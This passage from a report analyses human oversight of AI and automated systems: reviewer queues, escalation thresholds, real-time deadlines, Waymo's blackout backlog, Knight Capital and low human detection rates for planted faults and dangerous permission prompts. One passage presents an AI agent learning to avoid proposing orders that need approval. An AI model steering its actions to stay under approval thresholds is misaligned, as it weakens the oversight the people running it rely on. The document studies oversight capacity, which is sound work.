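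That is still only about half of the original five hours, although each engineer is as busy as the first one was. The wait is shorter because the engineers share a queue. If each had a separate queue receiving 1.8 rules an hour, the wait in both would be five hours, because one engineer would sometimes sit idle while rules waited for the other. Third Bit's *Pooled vs. Separate Queues* (2026) finds that a shared queue is always better for two identical servers, often cutting the wait by half or more.

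Smith and Whitt (1981) describe the same effect for telephone lines in *Resource Sharing for Efficiency in Traffic Systems*. Groups of 10 and 8 lines should block fewer calls when combined into one group of 18. Smith and Whitt write that combining systems "usually" helps. Combining may not help when the work is mixed. If one team does five-minute checks and another five-hour audits, the checks can get stuck behind the audits in a shared queue.

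At 90% utilisation, the average wait before a check begins falls from 4.5 hours with one engineer to about 46 minutes with five and about 20 minutes with ten. A large team can therefore work closer to full capacity than a small one for the same wait, as *Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems* explains.

Expert reviewers can rarely share all their work, though, because much of what they know concerns one system. Suppose one engineer knows city sites and receives 1.9 rules an hour to check, while a colleague knows rural sites and receives 1.1. City rules take ten hours and rural rules just over one, so the average is about 6.7 hours. If both engineers knew both kinds of site and could check every rule, the average would fall to about 1.1 hours with the same staff and the same checking speed.

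Sharing only part of the work brings much of this gain. If the rural engineer learns enough to take 0.4 city rules an hour, about a fifth of them, each engineer receives 1.5 rules an hour and every rule takes two hours on average. *On the Power of (Even a Little) Resource Pooling* (Tsitsiklis and Xu, 2012) analyses mixed systems like this, in which only a fraction of the capacity is available centrally. An operator with few specialists may be able to cut delays more cheaply by training each one to handle the simpler cases from a neighbouring field than by hiring.

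### Uneven arrivals and uneven checks

Real arrivals and checks are often less regular than the single-reviewer formula allows, and sometimes more regular. An approximation by the mathematician John Kingman covers both cases for a single reviewer:

*average wait before the check ≈ ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (a + s) ÷ 2 × average checking time*

Here *a* measures how much the gaps between arrivals vary, and *s* measures how much the checking times vary. Each is the variance divided by the square of the average. Both are 1 under the earlier assumptions, and both are 0 when all the gaps are equal and every check takes the same time.

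At 1.8 rules an hour, the average wait for the engineer would fall from 4.5 hours to 2.25 if every check took exactly 30 minutes. If instead nine checks in ten took 10 minutes and the tenth took three and a half hours, a manager tracking only average checking time would still see 30 minutes, but *s* would be 4 and the average wait would grow to 11.25 hours.

Irregular arrivals cause similar delays. A pipeline may deliver several candidates at the end of each search. If the same 1.8 rules an hour come in batches of four at random times, the average time to approval rises from five hours to 12.5. Delays also occur when the pipeline runs overnight and no engineer is working. A pipeline that runs around the clock at 0.6 rules an hour produces the same 14.4 a day, but 9.6 of them are waiting when the engineer arrives at 9 a.m. Even if the rules arrive at regular intervals, the engineer doesn't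 catch up until nearly 4 p.m., and a rule that arrives overnight waits about ten hours for its check to begin.

Errors that reviewers miss make checking times more uneven if the same people have to repair them. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) compares a team that does tasks by hand with one that checks AI drafts. In its example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. Checking a draft takes 30 minutes, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later comes back as extra work. Including these repairs, an AI-assisted task takes an average of 51 minutes of human time, but the measure of unevenness is 1.25, compared with 0.10 for tasks done by hand.

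If one task arrives every two hours, it waits about 42 minutes for the AI-assisted team and 33 minutes for the manual team. The AI-assisted team has the shorter queue only above 0.76 tasks an hour, where the manual team is so close to its limit that saving nine minutes per task matters more than the occasional long repair. These numbers were chosen to illustrate the model, not measured at a firm. Even so, an operator who records only the 30-minute check will probably underestimate the load on its engineers, especially where faults are rare but slow to fix.

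### Escalation and staffing

An operator can escalate only some outputs to an expert and let the rest pass. The escalation rule then determines the arrival rate of outputs for review. In *SARC*, a design for software that enforces limits on AI agents while they work, Besanson (2026) concludes that nobody can sensibly set such a rule without also deciding how many people will handle the escalations.

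In the paper's example, an AI purchasing agent needs a manager's approval for any order of €50,000 or more, and the software refuses the order if no decision comes within ten minutes. Suppose that 18 orders an hour reach this limit and that a manager needs five minutes for each. If the firm lowers the limit so that a quarter more orders qualify, the Erlang C model gives these waits:

| Managers | Orders escalated per hour | Average wait before anyone looks | Share waiting more than ten minutes |
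|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 6.4 minutes | 24% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 36 minutes | 71% |
| 3 | 22.5 | 1.7 minutes | 4% |
| 2 | 11.25 | 1.4 minutes | 4% |

A limit meant to make the firm more careful leaves most orders unseen when their ten minutes are up, unless the firm adds a third manager. The shares for two busy managers are somewhat too high, because refused orders would leave the queue and shorten it for the others. In the last row, the agent learns to avoid proposing orders that need approval, which halves the escalations. Besanson argues that this can help an overloaded queue more than hiring does, and here it works slightly better than adding a third manager.

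Besanson compares the average wait with the paper's "reversibility window", the time in which someone can still undo an action without the cost rising. If the wait is longer than the window, human approval comes too late to be useful. This test is lenient, because many orders can wait longer than the window even when the average is shorter. With two managers and 18 orders an hour, the average wait is well under ten minutes, but nearly a quarter of the orders wait more than ten. Escalating earlier, one of the paper's remedies, helps if it gives managers more time for each case, but it lengthens the queue if it means escalating more cases.

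When no one can respond in time, SARC treats the action as refused. Letting it through would remove the human check when the load is highest. At a validation gate, refusal keeps the existing rule in service. Whether that is harmless depends on the effects of delaying the new one.

### The price of a place in the queue

A fixed escalation rule ignores how busy the experts are at the moment. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out how the rule should change from hour to hour. In their model, each task arrives with a risk score *s* between 0 and 1, and a controller either lets the machine's decision stand or sends the task to a pool of experts. Escalation has a direct cost, the fee for the review, and an indirect one, because the task delays others behind it. The controller should escalate when

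*expected loss if nobody checks ≥ review fee + price of a place in the queue*

The price of a place in the queue is the amount by which total expected future costs rise when the queue is one task longer. Nobody is actually charged this amount, which economists call a shadow price.

For example, if the cost figures in the paper's simulation are read as dollars, an unchecked task with score *s* has an expected loss of $50 × *s*², and a review costs $2. If a place in the queue costs nothing, the controller escalates every task with a score of at least 0.2, where the expected loss is $2. If a place costs $6, the expected loss has to reach $8, which raises the threshold to 0.4. At $10.50, the threshold is 0.5.

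An expert with an empty queue will probably finish an extra task before it delays anyone, but when the queue is long, the extra task delays everyone who arrives before the experts next catch up. Wang and Rachev prove that the best risk threshold for sending a task to an expert therefore never falls as the queue grows, which they call "congestion shedding". This also keeps the queue under control, since fewer tasks join it as it gets longer. The operator could compute the thresholds in advance and have the software look up the right one for the current queue length.

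Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar result from the reviewer's side. In their model, a reviewer with a long queue skips more drafts and spends less time on each one they check. Each extra minute on one draft delays all the others, so this happens even when the reviewer is neither lazy nor tired.

### When the machine becomes less reliable

Reliability drift means a machine starts making more errors on tasks with the same risk score, for example because network traffic has changed since the scores were calibrated. In Wang and Rachev's simulation, drift doubles the expected loss to $100 × *s*². If a place in the queue still costs $6, the threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.28, so experts see more tasks.

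But more escalations mean longer queues, which raise the price of a place in the queue. The threshold would stay at 0.4 if the price rose to $14, and would rise if the price went any higher. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls or stays the same if drift adds at least as much to the loss from any unchecked task as to the price of a place. They consider this condition typical of fields such as health care and fraud detection, where a missed error does far more harm than a delay.

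The condition is hard to use because it depends on the price, which a manager can't know before solving the model. The paper's simulation meets the condition only if drift never raises the price, because a task with a score of zero causes no loss with or without drift. The simulated threshold falls anyway, which is possible because the condition is stricter than the result requires. Lowering the threshold during drift is therefore sensible when errors cause large losses and experts have time to spare, but it isn't a general rule.

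The operator can also accept more risk when the threshold falls. Suppose that drift raises the price from $6 to $10. The threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.35 and experts see more tasks, but the largest loss that the controller accepts on an unchecked task rises from $8 to $12. Similarly, in an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, risky drafts become more common, and the chance of error below which reviewers leave a draft unchecked rises from about 11% to about 33%. Their threshold is a true probability of error, whereas Wang and Rachev's is a score whose meaning changes.

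The simulation compares three ways to run a content moderation team that receives 10 tasks a minute:

| Policy | Average total cost | Average number of tasks with the experts | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Threshold responds to the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Threshold responds to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

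The best policy costs 55% less than the fixed threshold, and nearly all of that saving comes from responding to the queue. Responding to drift as well saves little more but cuts severe errors by almost half.

The fixed threshold is a weak baseline, however. By Little's law, an average of 0.22 tasks with the experts means that only about 3% of tasks reach them, so the policy is close to full automation. By the paper's cost figures, a fixed threshold that escalated about 40% of tasks would cost less than half as much. The paper also miscalculates the capacity of five experts who each handle 1.2 tasks a minute, giving 7.5 tasks a minute instead of 6. The simulation provides stronger evidence that experts are worth consulting than that the threshold needs to vary.

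### The limit of any threshold

Raising the threshold always shortens the queue, but a safety standard limits how far an operator can raise it. Wang and Rachev define the standard as a ceiling on the expected loss from unchecked tasks. Any task that scores above a certain cutoff must then go to an expert, however long the queue, and the cutoff is lower during drift. Averaging these compulsory reviews over good and bad periods gives the minimum workload. If that is more than the experts can handle, then under any policy either the queue grows forever or the operator breaks its own standard.

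Suppose a pipeline produces 10 rules an hour, and its operator's standard requires an expert to check 15% of them in normal weeks and 60% during drift. If drift affects one week in five, the compulsory workload averages 10 × (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 2.4 rules an hour. One engineer can check only 2 an hour, and a better threshold won't help. The operator has to hire another engineer, generate fewer rules or loosen the standard.

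Two engineers can check 4 rules an hour between them, which puts the operator on the safe side of the boundary, so the queue won't grow forever. Approval can still be slow. In a 40-hour week of drift, 6 rules an hour need a check, so about 80 are waiting by the end of the week, and the last one waits another 20 working hours.

In the extreme case, a strict validation gate, the standard requires every output to go to an expert, so the threshold is fixed at zero.

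### What the model leaves out

Wang and Rachev assume that all experts are interchangeable and share one queue, which is optimistic for reviewers with local knowledge. They also assume that the controller detects drift as soon as it begins. A real operator has to notice it first, and until then the software keeps using the threshold for normal times. In their model, drift starts and ends regardless of what the experts do, although in practice the experts' corrections could help retrain the machine and end the drift sooner.

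The most consequential assumption is that experts never make mistakes and work equally well under any load. A reviewer who catches only 70% of faulty outputs prevents only 70% of the expected loss. If the fee is $2 and a place in the queue costs $6, the expected loss has to reach about $11.40 before a review is worthwhile, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.48. If the detection rate also drops when the queue is long, as it may when reviewers are tired or hurried, escalating more outputs during a crisis protects less than the model predicts.

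Expert error also changes the capacity boundary. An operator with enough perfect experts could meet any standard by sending them every output. But if experts detect only 70% of faulty outputs, three in ten get through even when experts check everything, and hiring more experts can't meet a stricter standard.

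## What does waiting cost when a system must act in real time?

Even if an operator hires enough reviewers to keep the queue short, approvals can still come too late. A system works in real time if its answers lose their value after a deadline, which may be a fraction of a millisecond or several days away.

When there is a hard deadline, a late answer is useless, like a scheduling decision for a time slot that has already ended. In other cases, an answer loses value gradually, like a weather forecast that reaches a farmer partway through the day it describes.

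*Real-Time dApps for AI-RAN* (O'Shea, Pennybacker and Kharchenko, 2026) sorts 39 uses of AI in a single base station by what has to wait for the answer. In 13 of them, the radio processing can't continue until the AI has finished. In nine, the base station waits until a deadline, then makes a conventional decision if the AI hasn't answered. In the other 17, such as listening for interference, nothing waits, and a result two milliseconds late is still useful.

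A conventional decision keeps the network running after a missed deadline, but the scheduler has already lost the time it spent waiting. If the reply arrives after the slot has ended, the software has to discard it and plan the next slot from information that is one slot old.

The deadline covers the whole path from request to effect, including any time in a queue. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 139 lines of work on AI that interprets requests and chooses actions for a network. Fifty included a claim that the AI was fast enough for a particular control loop or time budget, but only four supported it with a matching measurement. In one of the review's own tests, every decision met a ten-second budget when requests arrived one at a time, but none did when about five arrived each second and had to queue. That queue was for software, which works much faster than a human reviewer.

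### Two clocks

An operator must meet two kinds of deadline. The action clock limits how long the system can take to act after each event, and the design clock limits how long engineers can take to replace the rule behind those actions as conditions change.

The scheduler in the network example has an action clock of half a millisecond. Its design clock might be a few hours if traffic shifts during the day, or many months if little changes. Approving the rule instead of each allocation means that no one has to approve anything within half a millisecond. But an operator that wants fresh rules several times a day can't wait five hours for each approval, so even approving rules can be too slow for the design clock.

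### A rule that loses half its advantage every two hours

Suppose the pipeline fits each new rule to current traffic, and the rule's advantage over the existing one halves every two hours from the moment the new rule is ready. After *t* hours, 2^(−*t*/2) of the advantage is left, so a one-hour wait leaves 71% and a five-hour wait leaves 18%. Because the advantage halves at a steady pace, the operator also receives those same shares of the rule's total lifetime benefit.

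Waits at a real gate vary. In the single-reviewer queue, they follow an exponential distribution, with an average of one hour when one rule arrives per hour and five hours when 1.8 arrive. Averaging the remaining advantage over that distribution gives

*average share left = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.35 × W)*

where *W* is the average time to approval in hours and 0.35 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the two-hour half-life. The result is 74% for an average of one hour and 37% for an average of five.

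The average shares are higher than 71% and 18% because a rule loses most of its advantage early. If the engineer approves one rule at once and another after ten hours, the average wait is five hours. The first rule keeps all of its advantage and the second keeps 3%, for an average of about 52%. If both had waited five hours, each would have kept only 18%. Compared with a five-hour wait, immediate approval preserves 82 percentage points more of the advantage, while a ten-hour wait preserves only 15 points less.

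Most rules do worse than the 37% average. When 1.8 rules arrive per hour, half of them take more than about three and a half hours and keep less than 30% of their advantage.

Sending the engineer more rules can also reduce the total benefit. The last column below multiplies the average share left by the number of rules per hour:

| Rules arriving per hour | Average time to approval | Share left if every wait is equal | Average share left with random waits | Benefit per hour (one fresh rule = 1) |
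|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 71% | 74% | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 2 hours | 50% | 59% | 0.89 |
| 1.8 | 5 hours | 18% | 37% | 0.66 |
| 1.9 | 10 hours | 3% | 22% | 0.43 |

The operator gets more total benefit from one rule an hour than from 1.8. The best rate is about 1.44 rules an hour, which keeps the engineer busy 72% of the time. These results assume that all rules start with the same advantage and that each serves a different site, so their benefits add up.

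The order of review also matters. If the engineer always picked the newest rule in the queue, the average time to approval at 1.8 rules an hour would still be five hours, but the average share left would rise from 37% to about 61%. The engineer would approve new rules while they were still useful, and the operator could withdraw the oldest ones.

The two-hour half-life is only an example. The loss depends on how the wait compares with the half-life. If they are equal, 59% of the advantage is left on average, and if the wait is a tenth of the half-life, 94% is left. A rule that stays useful for months loses almost none of its advantage in a five-hour queue.

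### How quickly do designs go stale?

Some evidence suggests that a good rule can fail when conditions change. In *Glia*, Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues (2025) had an AI system design rules for distributing requests among the processors that run a language model. The AI found that processors were running out of memory and restarting requests, so it wrote a rule that holds requests back until enough memory is free. The average time to complete a request fell from 40 seconds to under 23. The AI took less than two hours, while a human expert had needed more than two weeks to reach similar insights.

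The researchers then changed the workload, the hardware and the goal, which was now to start answering at least 90% of requests within 1.5 seconds. The expert's rule met this goal only up to 1.5 requests per second, while a new rule from the AI met it up to 7. The test changed all three conditions at once and ran in a simulator, so it shows that a specialised rule can become outdated, but not how often this happens in practice.

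The wait for approval also matters more when design is faster. If an expert spends 80 hours on a rule and approval takes five more, approval accounts for about 6% of the total time. If a machine finds the rule in two hours, the same approval accounts for about 71%.

### Four settings

Real-time systems differ in how long they can wait and in what they do if nobody answers:

| Setting | Time available | Time a person needs | Default when nobody answers | Where people sit |
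|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio scheduling | 0.1 milliseconds | 30 minutes to check a rule, in the running example | The base station makes a conventional decision | They approve rules and watch the network |
| Card payments | Seconds, while the customer waits | Minutes to look into a case | Software accepts or declines | They review blocked payments afterwards |
| Automated trading | A small fraction of a second | 45 minutes to stop a faulty system at Knight Capital | The system keeps trading unless a limit stops it | They approve software, set limits and watch positions |
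| Drivers taking back control | About 5 to 15 seconds of warning | 2.7 seconds on average, but sometimes much longer | The car slows down or takes other fallback action | In the driving seat |

Mobile networks already divide control by speed. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) describes two controllers in O-RAN, a set of specifications for building networks from interchangeable parts. One updates policies over seconds or longer, and the other typically acts within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. *Performance Characterization of dApps in Open Radio Access Networks* (2026) assigns policy management to the slower controller and the handover of moving phones between cells to the faster one. Decisions made in less than 10 milliseconds would go to small programs inside the base station, but the specifications don't yet include these programs, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for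 6G AI-RAN* (2026). An engineer has time to approve decisions only at the slowest level, which has no fixed upper time limit.

In the fastest systems, even passing a request to a second program on the same computer can take too long. O'Shea and colleagues sent the same scheduling request along several routes, with a deadline of 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds). On an idle computer, every route was fast enough. With a live base station running on the computer, one request in a thousand took at least 181 microseconds through one messaging system and 787 through another. The first system missed the deadline on 0.35% of requests, which would be seven misses a second if the scheduler sent one request per slot. For a direct call within the same program, the equivalent one-in-a-thousand figure was only about 5 microseconds. The researchers work for DeepSig, a vendor with an interest in the direct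 method, but they have published their raw measurements.

Card payments leave a little more time, but not enough for an analyst to phone the cardholder while the customer stands at the till. The software therefore decides first, and the analyst can lift a block later. Lifting it helps the customer with the next purchase but may come too late for the one that failed. But a bank can often hold a large transfer for a few hours without defeating its purpose.

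Of the people in the table, only drivers who take back control act on the action clock. A conditionally automated car drives itself until it meets a situation it can't handle, then asks the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this handover. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, which the review cites, the average was 2.72 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres in that time. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

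A car that allowed only the average takeover time would give many drivers too little time, because some take far longer than the rest. Researchers have suggested warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is common in experiments, although some of the reviewed studies found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation after that long. Recent experiments also differ, with drivers given five seconds in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* and eight in *Highly automated driving*. According to *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, the industry standards call for sufficient warning but don't specify how long it should be. The takeover times measured in that paper came from attentive young drivers, so they are probably shorter than most people would need.

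Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm, so a longer warning isn't always better. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend predicting how long each driver will need to take over and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the suggested warnings left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Even a well-chosen warning works only if the car can predict the problem that far ahead.

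### When many machines ask at once

Each of those cars has its own driver, but Waymo's driverless taxis share a pool of remote staff, so a car that needs help may have to wait for it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before they go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion.

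A Waymo manager acknowledged in testimony that some cars stood still at intersections while they waited, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Emergency workers also had trouble reaching the company, calling its hotline 31 times and once waiting 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The hotline does not handle the cars' requests, but Waymo blamed the same surge for both delays, according to the city's transport authority, the SFCTA.

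Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the vehicles generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. He attributed their problems during the blackout to a failure of operational management and saw no sign of a software failure. Stopping is usually a safe default for one car on a quiet street, but it is much less safe when many cars stop at busy intersections during an emergency.

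A blackout gives every car the same reason to request confirmation at the same time, so a team large enough for a busy day can fall behind within minutes. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new and is now adapting them to the current size of its fleet. It is giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed with more confidence, which should reduce requests. At a hearing in March 2026, a manager also said that Waymo can increase remote assistance with demand, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* This would help only if extra staff became available as quickly as the requests arrived.

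### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The failure at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, shows the opposite danger, a machine that doesn't wait when it should. The details below come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

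Knight had a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to track when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme starting on 1 August. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked.

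When the market opened on 1 August, the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for customer requests that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

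Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before trading began, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't show the permitted limits or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Staff looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to run Power Peg as well.

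### Which check would have helped?

Having a person approve each order would not have worked. The 212 customer orders were legitimate, so a reviewer would have had no reason to stop them. The problem was that the program repeatedly generated new orders from them, at more than a thousand per second, which was too fast for anyone to judge. Any single generated order would also have looked normal.

Requiring someone to approve the release could have prevented the loss. The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation could have revealed the missing code. The check would have added very little time to an installation that began on 27 July and took several days. But the reviewer would have had to look at the servers. Someone who read only the new code might well have approved it, since it worked correctly on the seven servers that had it.

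An automatic limit could have stopped the fault early, though not prevented it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't connected the limit to the program that sent the orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. The program could also have compared the orders it sent with the ones it received. A rule had required brokers to have automatic controls of this kind since 2011, and the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under that rule.

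The second check would have been the cheapest way to prevent this accident. An automatic limit would also have reduced the damage from faults that a reviewer missed, so Knight needed both. Staff were watching the system that day, but they had no instructions on when to disconnect it.

### Weighing delay against fast errors

Waiting for approval can cause missed deadlines and outdated designs, and a cautious default can also cause harm, as it did in San Francisco. If the machine acts without approval, it may repeat an error thousands of times before anyone stops it.

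Suppose a good rule is worth $1,000 if it takes effect at once and loses half its remaining value with every two hours of delay. One rule in ten is faulty, and the engineer stops 70% of the faulty ones. With an average wait of five hours, delay costs about $570 for each rule the pipeline submits. The engineer stops seven faulty rules in every hundred submitted, so the review is worth the delay only if a faulty rule would do more than about $8,200 of damage. With an average wait of one hour, that threshold falls to about $3,300. Including the engineer's pay would raise both thresholds.

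The damage depends on how fast a fault causes harm and how long it lasts. A faulty rule that costs $100 an hour would take more than three days to cause $8,200 of damage, while at the average rate of Knight's losses it would take about a twentieth of a second. If an alarm switched off the $100-an-hour rule after an hour, waiting five hours for approval would cost more than it saved. A quick and reliable way to stop a faulty rule weakens the case for making every rule wait.

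Keeping the existing rule while the new one is checked isn't always safe either. When Hamadanian and colleagues changed the conditions, the expert's rule missed its target at most of the traffic levels the new rule could handle. An operator in that position would have to choose between an unchecked rule and one that often misses its target.

### Can people oversee a system that acts faster than they can?

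People can't approve individual actions in a real-time system such as a scheduler or a trading program, but they can still oversee it by deciding which rules it uses and how much it may do without their approval.

*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outputs that serve only as advice, those that need a person's approval, and those that software may carry out within an authorised scope. One network can use all three for different decisions.

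If the design clock is also too fast for approval, engineers can approve rules in advance. Namvar and colleagues suggest keeping a library of specialised rules, such as one for fast-moving users and another for people who barely move. The software could then switch between approved rules as conditions change. Such a library isn't always necessary. In their work on error correction, the rules they developed under different conditions turned out to be equivalent.

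A library covers only the conditions engineers have thought of. Waymo's cars already had a rule for dark traffic signals, but the company hadn't prepared them well enough for thousands of dark signals at once. Engineers could instead let the software adjust its own rules within fixed limits, but they would then have to judge every rule those limits allow, which is harder than judging one.

A person watching the system can deal with some surprises, provided the damage stays tolerable until they step in. If someone at Knight had needed five minutes to notice the fault and disconnect the program, the firm would still have lost about $50 million at its average rate of loss. When harm builds up that quickly, the first response has to be automatic. Once a limit has stopped the system, people can take the time to find the cause and decide when to restart it.

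## How many faults do expert reviewers catch?

A validation gate stops only the faults that its reviewers recognise. In the example with a five-hour wait, review was worth the delay if a faulty rule would do more than about $8,200 of damage, assuming that the engineer stops 70% of faulty rules. If the engineer stopped only 35%, a faulty rule would have to do twice as much damage to justify the wait. Two recent experiments on AI output found detection rates well below 70%.

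### Two experiments with planted faults

To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know which outputs are faulty, so they often plant the faults themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small Python tasks each and had a coding agent write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent fault in the other two. Code with a silent fault passed the checks but broke a requirement or mishandled an unusual case. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

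Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an operator can't find bad approvals by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the fault. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time probably went into the repair itself.

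The rate also depended on the fault and the person. Participants fixed 8% of the silent faults in one task and 75% in another. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Few participants were experts, and none had worked on the code before, so a senior engineer who knows a system would probably catch more than 39% of its faults.

The catch rate for approval prompts is even lower. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic had an interest in a low figure because it wanted to replace these prompts with an automatic check. The testers also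 had no projects of their own to lose.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester faced only one such command, so these figures compare different people, not the same people over time. They suggest that long sessions make reviewers worse, but even the fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six, so fatigue can't explain most of those misses.

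### Attention declines during a long watch

Research on fading attention began in the Second World War, when trained British radar observers on patrol aircraft missed more and more signs of submarines as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory by having people watch a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and report the occasional double jump (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

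*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Reminding tired reviewers to be careful is therefore unlikely to help much.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from a non-signal (a loss of sensitivity), or they may adopt a stricter criterion and demand more evidence before reporting anything, which reduces both catches and false alarms. Their attention may also lapse completely for a while. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies in which criterion shifts and lapses reliably predicted the decline, but loss of sensitivity did not. If the same is true when people validate machine-generated solutions, some reviewers who miss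 a fault have noticed something odd and let it pass, and feedback about missed faults could help them as much as rest.

The clock test is an imperfect model of code review because a double jump is over in a moment, whereas an engineer can reread a line. The tank-crew review also describes complex monitoring tasks in which performance hardly declined over several hours, though observers missed signals throughout. Reading medical images is a closer comparison. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which radiologists' recall, the share of real cases they identified, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammogram readings.

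### Rare faults are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues established this in an experiment where people searched images for a target in a simulated baggage check. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. Their targets are even rarer, with rates well below 1% in cancer screening and baggage checks, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

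These searches resemble code review more than the clock test does, because the image stays in view until the expert chooses to move on (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). One explanation for the misses is that people who seldom find anything get used to answering "nothing here" and do so too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

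Reviewers therefore stop fewer faults per hour as a pipeline improves. Suppose Wolfe's miss rates apply to a gate where reviewers check 1,000 outputs. If 500 are faulty, they stop 465 and miss 35. If a better pipeline produces only 10 faulty outputs, they stop 7 and miss 3. The better pipeline is still safer because fewer faults reach the live system, but the gate now contributes very little. At 30 minutes a check, each fault stopped takes about 71 hours of review, compared with just over one hour before. Wolfe's miss rates come from picture searches, so the exact numbers may differ for code.

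### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when other information contradicts them. In one experiment, pilots received a false automated alert to shut down an engine. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced it to idle. People also overlook problems that a system fails to flag. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers had a device that warned them when aircraft were on course to come too close. When the device missed one such conflict, considerably fewer controllers noticed it than when they had worked without the device.

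A passed test at a validation gate can have a similar effect to a silent warning device. In interviews before the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant admitted to reading little of an agent's work unless something was broken. The experiment suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults in tasks that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The result needs repeating, because the second group is very small and participants did about as well after a visible failure as before one over the whole experiment (40% against 39%).

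An AI reviewer can also steer people's attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers focused on the places the reviews flagged. They found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

### Losing practice

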